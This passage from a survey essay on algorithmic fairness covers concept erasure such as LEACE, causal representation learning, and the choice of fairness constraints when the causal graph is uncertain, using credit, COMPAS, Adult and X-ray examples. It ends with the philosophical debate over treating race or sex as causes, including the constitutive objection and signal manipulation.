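| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the linear model's accuracy far more than the variant did, and it protected patients no better once the diagnosis was known. Another published method subtracts the overall average difference between the groups. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this made tubes easier for a neural network to detect than in the original representations.

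The variant needs data labelled with both the diagnosis and the attribute, and its advantage depends on a strong association between them. The average gain in accuracy was small and did not pass the researchers' significance test on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, most of them weakly associated.

### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe trained on the erased representations is mathematically certain to do no better than guessing on the data used to fit LEACE, so an auditor who gets this result can't treat it as evidence of anything else. In the celebrity photographs, such a probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 every time. On new photographs, linear probes reached about 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

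Linear erasure leaves that much behind because groups with the same average can still differ in other ways. If a feature is 0 for every man and −1 or 1 equally often for women, both averages are zero and logistic regression can't use it to predict sex, but checking whether the feature is zero reveals the person's sex. The rest of the model is usually nonlinear and can make this check. *LEACE* conjectures that no method could stop every nonlinear model from recovering the erased attribute without damaging the representation, unless the designer knew in detail how the data arose.

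In the X-ray study, the representation still contains information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides after LEACE, as the last row of the table shows. An auditor could miss this by comparing the probe with a prediction from the diagnosis alone. That prediction detects a tube with an AUC of 0.886, while the attack without access to the diagnosis reached only 0.804 after LEACE.

Running more probes helps but cannot rule out a difference between groups. Smola and Smola prove that two groups can match on any finite list of averages an auditor chooses and still have different distributions. But well-chosen comparisons can detect almost all of the difference. On the COMPAS records, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two such comparisons.

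A successful probe is ambiguous too. If a representation contains a perfect diagnosis and nothing else, a probe can still correctly guess the sex of 80% of the patients in the hospital archive. Kumar and colleagues saw this in adversarial training, where the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level the label alone would allow. A model may also contain information it does not use, as Chen and Xiao's test with CVs suggested.

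Researchers sometimes test whether a model uses a concept by erasing it and checking whether performance drops. *LEACE* did this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in seven language models with 160 million to 30 billion parameters. The procedure erased the concept at each layer in turn, passing the edited numbers on to the next layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, which is good evidence that the model relies on parts of speech.

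The size of the effect depends on the erasure method. An earlier method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it also destroyed information unrelated to parts of speech. Kumar and colleagues show that such damage can mislead researchers, because repeated deletion lowered the accuracy of classifiers that had never used the concept. They suggest first testing any removal method on a classifier known to ignore the concept.

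They also suggest constraining predictions rather than representations, because a constraint on predictions is easier to define and closer to what fairness requires. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did this with their chatbot reward models, so they didn't need to know where the model stored the concept.

### Which hidden factors are the causes

A more ambitious approach, causal representation learning, is to try to recover the hidden factors that produced the text or image. Its basic difficulty is identifiability, meaning whether the data are enough to determine those factors.

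Suppose every scan depends on two hidden factors, the mark of a disease M and the patient's build B. They are independent and follow the same bell curve. Now define

S = (M + B)/√2 and T = (M − B)/√2.

S and T are also independent, follow the same bell curve, and determine M and B exactly. A model that describes scans using S and T fits any number of scans as well as one that uses M and B. But a developer who removed S from the first model because it varies with sex would discard half of the information about the disease.

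Recording A helps if only B differs between the sexes. If men in the dataset are also ill more often, M differs between the sexes too, and the data alone are not enough to identify which difference comes from A's influence. The same problem caused the probes' and erasers' errors, and more scans from the same source do not solve it.

Recent work adds assumptions about how the data vary between sources. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, use data from several environments E, such as hospitals, and consider three possible causal structures. Each calls for a different condition on the representation:

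| Structure | Condition | Fairness measure if A replaces E |
|---|---|---|
| The label influences the input | φ(X) ⊥ E \| Y | Equalized odds |
| The input influences the label, and a hidden factor affects the input | Y ⊥ E \| φ(X) | Calibration across groups |
| Part of the input influences the label, and a hidden factor affects both the label and another part | φ(X) ⊥ E | Demographic parity |

Behnam and Wang's method trains one representation with penalties for all three conditions and gradually shifts the weight to the condition that the representation can satisfy while still predicting the label. The idea is that enforcing the right condition reduces accuracy only slightly, whereas enforcing a wrong one removes useful information from the representation. They report that the method recovered the true structure in artificial and partly artificial data.

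The guarantee requires one of the three structures to be correct. Behnam and Wang justify this by supposing that environments act through hidden common causes and do not change how the input and the label affect each other. The environments must also differ in their distributions of inputs, of inputs given the label, and of labels given the input. The conditional independence tests assume that each variable has additive noise.

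These assumptions are hard to check in the settings that motivate the method. In Behnam and Wang's clinical example, symptoms, biomarkers and vital signs each follow a different one of the three structures, but the theory assumes one structure for the whole dataset. If sex replaces hospital as the environment variable, there are usually only two environments, and a developer cannot collect more to obtain the required variation. The method also selects a condition on distributions, and satisfying such a condition does not determine how any individual's result would change if A were different, as Fawkes and Evans showed for predictions.

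## Choosing constraints when the causal graph is uncertain

The choice of constraint depends on the causal graph, and most datasets fit more than one graph. A developer who picks the wrong graph can create the kind of unequal treatment she wanted to prevent.

### One credit score, two explanations

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) presents two causal graphs that produce identical records. Suppose, using the paper's numbers, that a lender buys a credit score from a vendor and approves everyone who scores above zero. The applicants form two equally large groups, and 88% of group 1 and 12% of group 0 repay.

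Under the profiling graph, people's reliability affects their financial record. The vendor adds a point to that record for members of group 1 and subtracts one for members of group 0, perhaps guessing the group from the language spoken at home. Under the income graph, group influences income, income alone determines the chance of repayment, and the score is income in some standard unit.

Under either graph, the lender approves 98% of the people in group 1 who would repay, but only 50% of those in group 0. It can satisfy equalized odds by moving the cut-off to 1 for group 1 and to −1 for group 0. In both groups, it then approves 84% of the people who would repay and 16% of those who wouldn't.

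| Cut-offs | If the profiling graph is right | If the income graph is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | Group 0 needs a better record than group 1 | Everyone needs the same income |
| 1 for group 1, −1 for group 0 | Everyone needs the same record | Group 1 needs a higher income than group 0 |

The adjusted cut-offs lower accuracy from 92% to 84% under both graphs. The loss comes from undoing the vendor's adjustment under the profiling graph, and from treating people differently despite the same income and chance of repaying under the income graph. If the income graph is correct and the lender accepts income as a resolving variable, no constraint is needed. If the lender doesn't accept it, it needs demographic parity, which the adjusted cut-offs miss by 52 points.

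The lender could not determine what the score measures by adding columns for record, income and home language, so it has to ask the vendor.

### What data can settle

Causal discovery algorithms infer graphs from the independences in a dataset. Suppose A and C are associated but are independent given B. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all fit this pattern, so an algorithm draws the links without arrowheads. Only a collider, A → B ← C, produces a different pattern. Stronger assumptions, for example about the form of the noise, can determine the direction of more links, but they need justification.

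*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found that three well-known causal discovery algorithms frequently failed to produce a single definite graph from the Adult income records. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) also applied three discovery procedures to Adult in *Causal Humility*, and pathways relevant to fairness could be present, absent or unresolved depending on the procedure. These disagreements matter because even slight differences in structure can significantly change estimates of causal fairness, according to *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022).

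The parts of the causal graph that the data can't determine have to come from knowledge of how the data arose. Sex at birth precedes education, and readers vote on a review after it is written, so the later variable in each pair can't cause the earlier one. Confounding and selection can produce the same association between A and Y but call for different constraints. Someone who knows why certain cases entered the dataset can tell which of the two is present.

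### Using only variables that are safe in every graph

A developer may not need the whole causal graph to find acceptable inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Wei and colleagues, 2022) starts from a graph with some directions missing and sorts the variables into three kinds. The protected attribute A influences definite descendants in every complete graph consistent with the partial one, possible descendants in only some of them, and definite non-descendants in none. A model that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever of these complete graphs is right.

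In simulated data with ten variables, changing A shifted the predictions of a model that left out only A by 0.200 on average. Also leaving out A's definite descendants reduced this shift to 0.023, and leaving out its possible descendants too reduced it to zero. But the predictions became much less accurate, with the typical error rising from 0.64 to 1.03 and then to 1.14.

In that test, Zuo and colleagues derived the missing directions from the true graph. When they learned the graph from the simulated data instead, the strictest model still changed its predictions by 0.079 (appendix to *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*). The guarantee fails if the discovery algorithm makes a mistake.

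If nothing in the graph influences A, every other variable is either definitely a descendant of A or definitely not one. Suppose A → B and the direction between B and C is unknown. If A and C have no direct link, an arrow C → B would make B a collider, which the algorithm would have detected, so the arrow must be B → C. If A and C do have a direct link, it must run from A to C because nothing influences A. In both cases, C is a descendant of A.

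Under this assumption, Zuo and colleagues analysed the mathematics grades of 395 students. In the learned graph, sex influenced only study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking. A model that excluded sex and these four variables had a typical error of 3.51 grade points, compared with 3.49 for a model that used every variable. The exclusions barely reduced accuracy, but the method assumes no hidden confounders and no selection bias.

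### Repeating an audit across many graphs

An auditor can also check whether a finished model looks unfair under all the plausible graphs. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, do this in four steps:

1. State which arrows are impossible, for instance any arrow into sex.
2. Resample the training data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and list every graph that fits its output.
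3. Fit equations to each graph and use them to calculate what each person's record would have been with a different value of A.
4. Run the model on these records and report how often its answer changes, with an interval that covers 95% of the graphs.

In a simulation with one sensitive attribute and two other variables, the conclusion depended heavily on step 1. The table shows the share of a logistic regression's negative predictions that would turn positive if people in group 0 had belonged to group 1.

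| Assumption | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| A comes before both variables | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| A does not influence the first variable | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

Forbidding one arrow turned strong evidence of unfairness into strong evidence of fairness. Both intervals are fairly narrow because they measure only how much the estimates vary across the graphs that the auditor allowed. If she forbids an arrow that really exists, the interval doesn't reflect that error.

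On the COMPAS reoffending records, the auditors assumed that race, age and sex come before the other variables in the causal order and do not influence one another. This left 352 graphs, counting repeats across samples. Depending on the type of classifier, between 28% and 39% of the positive predictions for Black defendants would have changed if the defendants had been white. For one classifier the interval had almost no width, but none of the graphs included hidden common causes.

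### Bounds when hidden causes are possible

When there are hidden common causes, even the correct graph may not determine how strongly the protected attribute A influences a decision. Partial identification gives the range of effects that fit the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) estimates such ranges by sampling complete causal models that could have produced the data.

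The obstacle is that a hidden cause could take any form. For categorical data, however, it is provably enough to consider hidden variables with a limited number of states. For example, if four yes-or-no variables share hidden causes, 17 states are enough: one for each of the 2⁴ combinations, plus one for the fairness measure. The program repeatedly guesses the hidden states and the equations, keeps them consistent with the records, and calculates the measure. It then reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

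They applied this to the COMPAS score itself, counting a score above 5 as high. Being over 30 instead of under 30 had a direct effect of between −23.5 and +0.1 percentage points on the chance of a high score. The effect of sex through criminal record and current charge was between −5.8 and +17.4 points, so even its direction is unclear.

The estimates for race fell in a narrow range, but their interpretation depends on the graph. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues allowed a hidden common cause wherever the discovery algorithm left one possible, and their final graph had no directed path from race to the score. They therefore attributed the whole gap, which they estimated at 23 to 28 points, to common causes and concluded that the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race.

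Valério and colleagues used records from the same court system and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested new classifiers rather than the original score, but another crucial difference was that their graph allowed race to influence a defendant's criminal record. In Rho and colleagues' graph, hidden causes accounted for the association between race and criminal record. Rho and colleagues used a single graph for each attribute, so their ranges don't reflect this disagreement.

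### How much error would overturn the result

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied it to predictions of law students' first-year grades. They built a predictor that was counterfactually fair if no hidden factor influenced both college grades and admission test scores. They then supposed that the unexplained parts of these two variables were correlated, refitted the causal model, and calculated how much the predictions would change if a student's race were different.

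The predictor became less fair as the assumed correlation grew, though it stayed fairer than ordinary models with or without race as an input. That comparison is rough because the ordinary models' unfairness was measured by their distance from the fair predictor. An expert can then judge whether the correlation could plausibly be strong enough to make the predictor unacceptable.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, did the same for group fairness measures. An auditor states what might be wrong with the data, such as incorrect labels or people missing from the sample, and sets a limit on how common the problem is. A program then searches for the worst value of the measure that is consistent with the data and that limit.

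In one test, a predictor was trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult dataset. If up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the true violation could be as large as mathematically possible. A rough calculation suggests why. About a third of the people in Adult are women, and about 11% of those women have high incomes. High-income women therefore make up less than 4% of the records, so errors in 5% of the labels could affect all of them.

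This is a worst case that real errors are unlikely to match. Still, all 14 datasets that Fawkes and colleagues examined had at least one of the three problems they studied, and about 60% had all three. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, partly because it doesn't use labels, so wrong labels can't affect it. This robustness makes demographic parity easier to verify, but it is not a reason to choose it if the graph calls for equalized odds.

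### Selection into the data

Selection is harder to deal with because it can undermine the assumption that A shares no cause with the other variables. That assumption is reasonable for sex at birth in a whole population, where sex is assigned almost as randomly as treatment in a medical trial. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that it can fail among the people who end up in a dataset.

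Their main example is law school. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are very determined, but society discourages women from applying. Out of 100 men and 100 women, these people apply:

| | Very determined | Others | Share of applicants who are very determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 67% |
| Women | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% |

Sex and determination are unrelated in the population but associated among applicants, because both affect who applies. The association looks just like one that a common cause would produce.

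Many of the less determined male applicants would never have applied had they been born female. A causal model that ignores this selection implies instead that the male applicants, had they been born female, would on average resemble the women who applied. The model therefore treats the women's greater determination as an effect of sex, and a predictor that is "counterfactually fair" under the model removes that effect. Fawkes and colleagues prove that such a predictor satisfies demographic parity among applicants, and argue that it guarantees nothing more. A predictor based only on determination would actually be counterfactually fair but would fail demographic parity.

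Equalized odds does not solve the problem either. Determination is in the unaffected part W and directly influences selection, so W generally remains associated with A after conditioning on the label.

The usual assumption is sometimes provably false. Women make up about half of the population but only a third of the Adult dataset, so a woman's overall chance of being included is a little under half of a man's. The assumption requires the same ratio between each woman's chance and the chance she would have had as a man. But Adult includes everyone in the census sample who meets fixed rules on matters such as hours worked and earnings. A woman who meets them is certain to be included, so her chance as a man would have to be about 210%, which is impossible.

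No model of the usual kind can therefore give correct counterfactuals for sex in Adult. Valério and colleagues found with high confidence that classifiers trained on Adult are counterfactually unfair to women, but their method assumes no selection, so this result undermines their finding. A dataset that passes the check may still have the problem. Fawkes and colleagues advise developers to justify the assumption of no selection in another way, such as by showing that they sampled people at random.

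### What a developer can report

Suppose a bank predicts repayment from its own customers' records and suspects several sources of bias. It could list the graphs it considered, the constraint each one implies, and what each means for two possible proxies, first name and income.

| Graph | Constraint | First name | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded missed payments more strictly for one group | Demographic parity | Remove its influence | Keep |
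| The bank kept or deleted records depending on group and repayment | Equalized odds | Remove its influence | Keep |
| People chose the bank because of their group and their finances | Calibration across groups, if the score keeps all relevant information | Remove its influence | Keep |
| Group influences income, which influences repayment | Demographic parity, unless income is a resolving variable | Remove its influence | Depends on whether income is a resolving variable |

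The decision about first names is the same under every graph, so the bank can defend it without knowing which graph is correct. The decision about income is different in the last row, and the choice of constraint changes from row to row. The bank could use payment logs and its rules for keeping records to rule out some graphs. Such evidence would not settle whether income is an acceptable reason for unequal scores, because that is a moral or legal question.

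Zanna and colleagues propose a standard document, the Causal Card, for reporting causal findings. It lists the graph, the important assumptions and omissions, whether the findings hold under alternative graphs, and what action the evidence can support. They want "unresolved" to count as a legitimate result. They also warn that conditions tend to disappear as people pass findings on. For example, an analyst may find no path from sex to a decision in one graph with one set of variables, and a later summary may say that sex does not affect the decision.

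## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

Comparing several causal graphs helps only if one of them could be right. Most of the graphs so far have arrows leading out of race or sex, and some critics think no such graph can be right, however much the analyst knows about the data. This matters for proxies because an analyst who draws the arrow A → P assumes that the attribute and the proxy are separate things.

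A hypothetical CV screener scores applicants out of 100 and reacts to two entries, the name and the university. Some names are typical of Black Americans and others of White Americans, and some applicants attended a historically Black university. The screener deducts 10 points if either entry suggests that the applicant is Black.

| | Historically Black university | Other university |
|---|---|---|
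| Name typical of Black applicants | 60 | 60 |
| Name typical of White applicants | 60 | 70 |

### The constitutive objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race cannot be a cause in the sense these graphs require. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the same argument about sex, using the Berkeley admissions case. It has five steps:

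1. An arrow from sex to department choice implies that these are separate things and that one influences the other through a mechanism of its own.
2. Causal graphs assume that such mechanisms are modular, which means that an intervention on one leaves the others as they were. An analyst who holds department fixed to isolate the direct effect of sex relies on this.
3. Sex and race are social categories. Being a woman in a given society consists partly in how others treat women and what they expect of them, including which subjects they encourage women to study.
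4. Patterns such as women's choice of department are therefore part of what the category is, and not effects of it.
5. Changing these patterns changes the category too. The mechanisms are not modular, and the graph misdescribes the world.

The fourth step depends on the difference between causing something and constituting it, or making it what it is. A rock hitting a window causes it to break, but August does not cause summer in the northern hemisphere, because it is part of summer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is Catholicism. If every Catholic stopped going to Sunday Mass and attended a synagogue on Saturdays, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion. But a modular graph with an arrow between "Catholic" and "Sunday Mass" implies that everything else about Catholicism would stay the same.

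To defend the third step, they ask why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but nobody would pass a law against it, though they might if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. If sex were only a bodily feature, the arrow from sex to admission would be no more worrying than one from earlobes. It is worrying because of the wider social pattern, which appears in the graph among the effects of sex.

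An older objection is that race cannot be a cause because nobody can change a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann considers this a practical obstacle and thinks the real problem is what such a change would mean. A related argument, which Silva dismisses as an "old favorite zombie", is that no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many parts and no obvious intervention controls all of them. That conclusion doesn't follow, since a researcher could study one part at a time. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have a stronger premise, that the parts do not keep their meaning when one of them changes.

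The premise is more convincing for whole societies than for individuals. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can skip Mass and that a researcher can describe such a person to an employer. Likewise, editing one CV does not change what race means in the United States. Their objection is stronger against questions such as how Berkeley would have treated women if men and women had applied to mathematics at equal rates. People might then no longer think of mathematics as a male subject, and admissions officers might judge women differently.

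Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also offer no test for which features constitute a category. They leave open even whether belief in the pope's infallibility is part of what it is to be Catholic.

### What happens to proxies

If a variable is part of what race or sex is, it cannot be separated from the attribute as a proxy. A screener that marks down applicants from historically Black universities would then be acting on race itself. Calling department choice a resolving variable would allow the university to act on part of what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the distinction between sex and some of its supposed effects doesn't matter for deciding what counts as discrimination.

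Kohler-Hausmann draws a similar conclusion about US law, which distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of race) from disparate impact (a neutral rule with unequal effects). She rejects versions of this distinction that attribute disparate treatment to race alone and disparate impact to something merely correlated with race. Path-specific fairness has the same problem, because it still switches race between white and Black at the top of a diagram and follows the effects down each path (essay in Phenomenal World, 2019).

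This doesn't make every use of such a variable wrong. Kohler-Hausmann defines discrimination as acting on or reproducing some aspect of the category in a morally objectionable way. An employer who prefers certain universities would therefore have to defend the preference on moral grounds, given what race is in the employer's society. Kilbertus and colleagues also allow for moral judgement, but they make it by labelling variables in a finished causal graph. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that identifying discrimination first requires an account of the category and a theory of what is fair.

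The objection applies to some proxies more than others. Historically Black universities exist because of segregation, so there is a strong case that they are part of what race is in the United States. A name typical of one racial group is better described as a sign people use to recognise race. If an email provider happens to be more popular with one group, it is hard to see how it could be part of what race is, so the distinction between attribute and proxy still holds there.

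### Which counterfactual is meant

Even someone who rejects the constitutive objection has to say what it means to imagine a person as a different race. Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, a Black defendant whom a judge or an algorithm has rated high-risk. To imagine Bob as White, we might suppose that he had White parents or White grandparents. We would also have to decide whether the parents we imagine would have raised him in the same mostly Black neighbourhood.

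The answer can determine whether a tool counts as fair. Suppose the tool scores defendants only by the arrest rate in the neighbourhood where they grew up. If the White Bob grew up in the same place, he gets the same score and the tool is counterfactually fair. If he grew up somewhere with a lower arrest rate, the tool fails. The definition f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) cannot settle this, because it requires a definite X(a′). Anthis and Veitch say they do not try to resolve the ambiguity.

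The same problem arises for sex. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses an example from Robin Dembroff and colleagues in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, which suggests sex discrimination. If he had been a woman married to a woman, he would still have lost it, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. Choosing between these counterfactuals requires deciding whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex.

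Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, trace the ambiguity to the way philosophers evaluate such statements. On one standard account, "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" is true if she is admitted in the imagined worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. But similarity is vague, and the usual guidance on ranking worlds, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, is little help with social categories. Causal models keep fixed whatever does not depend on race, but someone still has to decide what that is. The computer scientist Judea Pearl replies that people share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people see the social world from different positions and may build different models.

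Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask which theory of race the method needs. Some philosophers deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to vary. Others consider race a social construct that matters for understanding and fighting injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that it can be varied apart from that purpose. They suggest that perhaps only a biological theory fits, but regard that theory as scientifically outdated. They want developers to state which theory of race they have adopted, whom they consulted, what they lose by turning race into a variable, and whether evaluating the counterfactual another way would change the answer. They do not call for a ban on counterfactuals.

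### Intervening on the proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues avoid intervening on race by intervening on proxies such as names, visual features or the language spoken at home. They test whether predictions change with the proxy, and race does not appear in that test. Race enters only when the analyst chooses the proxies, which by definition must be descendants of race in the causal graph. Someone who did not accept that race causes these features could still choose the same proxies from knowledge of society.

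This works well for the name on a CV because a developer can change the name and leave everything else alone. The screener clearly fails the test, since some applicants' scores change between 60 and 70 when only the name changes.

The university is harder to test, because attending a different one might also have changed the applicant's skills and later jobs. Editing that line of the CV would miss these effects. The test covers them too, so the developer has to estimate how universities affect the rest of a CV. Race is associated with both the university and the rest of the CV, so the developer has to bring it back into the analysis, much as with sex in the example of programming courses. This doesn't require treating race as a cause, because the developer could use it only as a recorded column that helps to adjust for other differences.

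Intervening on proxies therefore covers only variables that someone has named, has labelled as suspect and can change separately. It leaves out information carried by the tone of a text or spread across the numbers in a learned representation. It also does not help anyone decide whether to call the university a proxy or a legitimate qualification.

### Changing the perceived attribute

Another reply moves the intervention from the applicant to the decision-maker. James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011), whose version Kohler-Hausmann describes in detail, treat the race an employer perceives as the cause. The employer perceives race at a particular time, so a researcher can hold fixed everything the applicant did before then. The effect of perceived race on the employer's response is then well defined, even if nobody can say what the applicant would have been like with a different race.

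Hiring audits seem to measure the effect of race or sex. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names and found that the chance of a callback depended on whether the name was typically Black or typically White. Gao, Jiang and Yan used the same idea to test language models.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that an employer who knows about segregation may read identical CVs differently, taking a high-school diploma to mean one thing for a Black applicant and another for a White one. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly White school or from an integrated one, or add a test score, but each choice reflects a view about which applicants deserve equal treatment. She still accepts audits as evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they are persuasive because most people agree that applicants with these credentials should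 get the same response, not because they isolate race.

This objection matters less for an audit that tests how a screener behaves. If the screener gives the same diploma less weight when the name changes, the gap in scores includes that difference, as it should. The objection matters more when someone treats the gap as a complete measure of racial discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, warn that the legal stakes are high because some US Supreme Court justices also define disparate treatment as an outcome that race causes.

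A study of perceived race covers the signs of race available when a decision is made, such as a name, a photograph or a voice, but leaves out earlier discrimination. Suppose an applicant went to a less prestigious university because a better one rejected her for her race. An employer who then marks her down for her degree may not know her race. Weinberger makes a similar point about qualifications in general, and concludes that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a causal model.

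### Race as a cause that works through signals

Others defend race as a cause. Weinberger describes a thought experiment by Alexandre Marcellesi (2013) in which altering a foetus's genes changes the future child's race, understood biologically. Even if this made sense, an applicant who complains about a rejection last week is not asking what would have happened if she had lived another life, in which she might never have applied. In the screener example, such an intervention could change her name, her university and almost everything else on her CV, so its effect would combine the influence of every proxy downstream of race without separating any of them.

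Weinberger's own proposal, signal manipulation, uses three variables: the category C, a signal S that reliably tracks it, and the outcome Y. The researcher changes S to the value it would have had if C had been different, without changing C. An ordinary intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, so a name assigned without regard to race would not indicate race. For signal manipulation, the researcher has to choose names that do. Bertrand and Mullainathan consulted birth records and surveyed people about the names. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American but which respondents did not recognise as such.

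This does not reduce race to its signals or require a biological theory. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. It is a social fact that originals cost more than near-identical forgeries, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But a researcher can measure the effect of authenticity on price by offering buyers a genuine painting labelled as a forgery. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway (2006) similarly used darkness to weaken the signal of race without changing anyone's race. They compared traffic stops by day with stops at night, when police can less easily see a driver's race.

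Manipulating the signals of race or sex avoids much of the constitutive objection because it does not require the category itself to change. But the signals must still be separable from one another. If the auditor swaps only the name on a CV that lists a historically Black university, the score stays at 60, and she might wrongly conclude that the screener ignores race. Weinberger concedes that the name test does not work if the neighbourhood or college still reveals race.

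Swapping both entries raises the score to 70. But if the two universities teach different skills, the increase also reflects the value of those skills. Weinberger accepts that deciding which signals to hold fixed requires a normative assumption about what an employer may consider. An auditor who thinks the university is a fair qualification would hold it fixed, and one who thinks the screener uses it only to infer race would swap it.

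The method stops working when there is no clear limit to the signals that must be changed. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, a group of academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the candidate's words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. A better test might have him smile less, but then other gestures would have to change too. Eventually, asking how people would have treated Clinton as a man becomes the same as asking how society treats male and female politicians.

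Signal manipulation therefore covers a name or a small set of signals that the auditor can change together. It does not cover open-ended bundles of signals, such as a person's manner in an interview, and it cannot separate race from class if the same signals indicate both. Weinberger also sets aside indirect proxies, such as the postcodes lenders have used to exclude minority neighbourhoods.

Weinberger thinks that giving up causal tests would severely weaken legal protection, because the law has to distinguish rejecting someone for their race from rejecting them out of personal dislike. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's earlobe example explains why rejecting someone for their race is a special wrong, but it doesn't show whether that happened to a particular applicant. Swapping the name on an application can provide evidence of this. Kohler-Hausmann accepts audits, which suggests that she would use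 name swaps.

### Risk invariance

The remaining reply, risk invariance, compares a predictor's average loss across populations, so it does not require deciding how or where a person would have grown up if their race or sex were different. Makar and D'Amour draw an arrow from the sensitive attribute to the input, but their proof that equalized odds implies risk invariance does not depend on interpreting that arrow as an effect of race or sex. The proof assumes only that people with the same label and the same recorded attribute have similar inputs in every population.

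The constitutive objection can still apply, though, because that similarity is an assumption about what stays fixed. X-rays of women with pneumonia would plausibly look much the same if more pneumonia patients were women. It is less plausible that CVs would stay the same if far more of a profession's best workers were Black, because which universities Black applicants attended, and perhaps what those universities taught, might also change.

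Suppose the screener's label is whether someone would do the job well. An applicant's name fits Makar and D'Amour's anti-causal graph because it reveals race and has no effect on ability. The university they attended may not fit, since good teaching improves ability and the input then influences the label. Makar and D'Amour say fairness and robustness are related quite differently in such tasks.

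Where the graph fits, the constraint covers names and any other proxies of the same type, including combinations that nobody has listed. The screener would also violate it in the case that the name swap missed, because among equally able applicants, Black applicants would more often have one of the two entries that lower the score, and so would score lower on average.

It leaves out discrimination already in the label, for example from managers' biased appraisals. Because the constraint applies to groups, it also cannot show whether an individual applicant would have got an interview under a different name.
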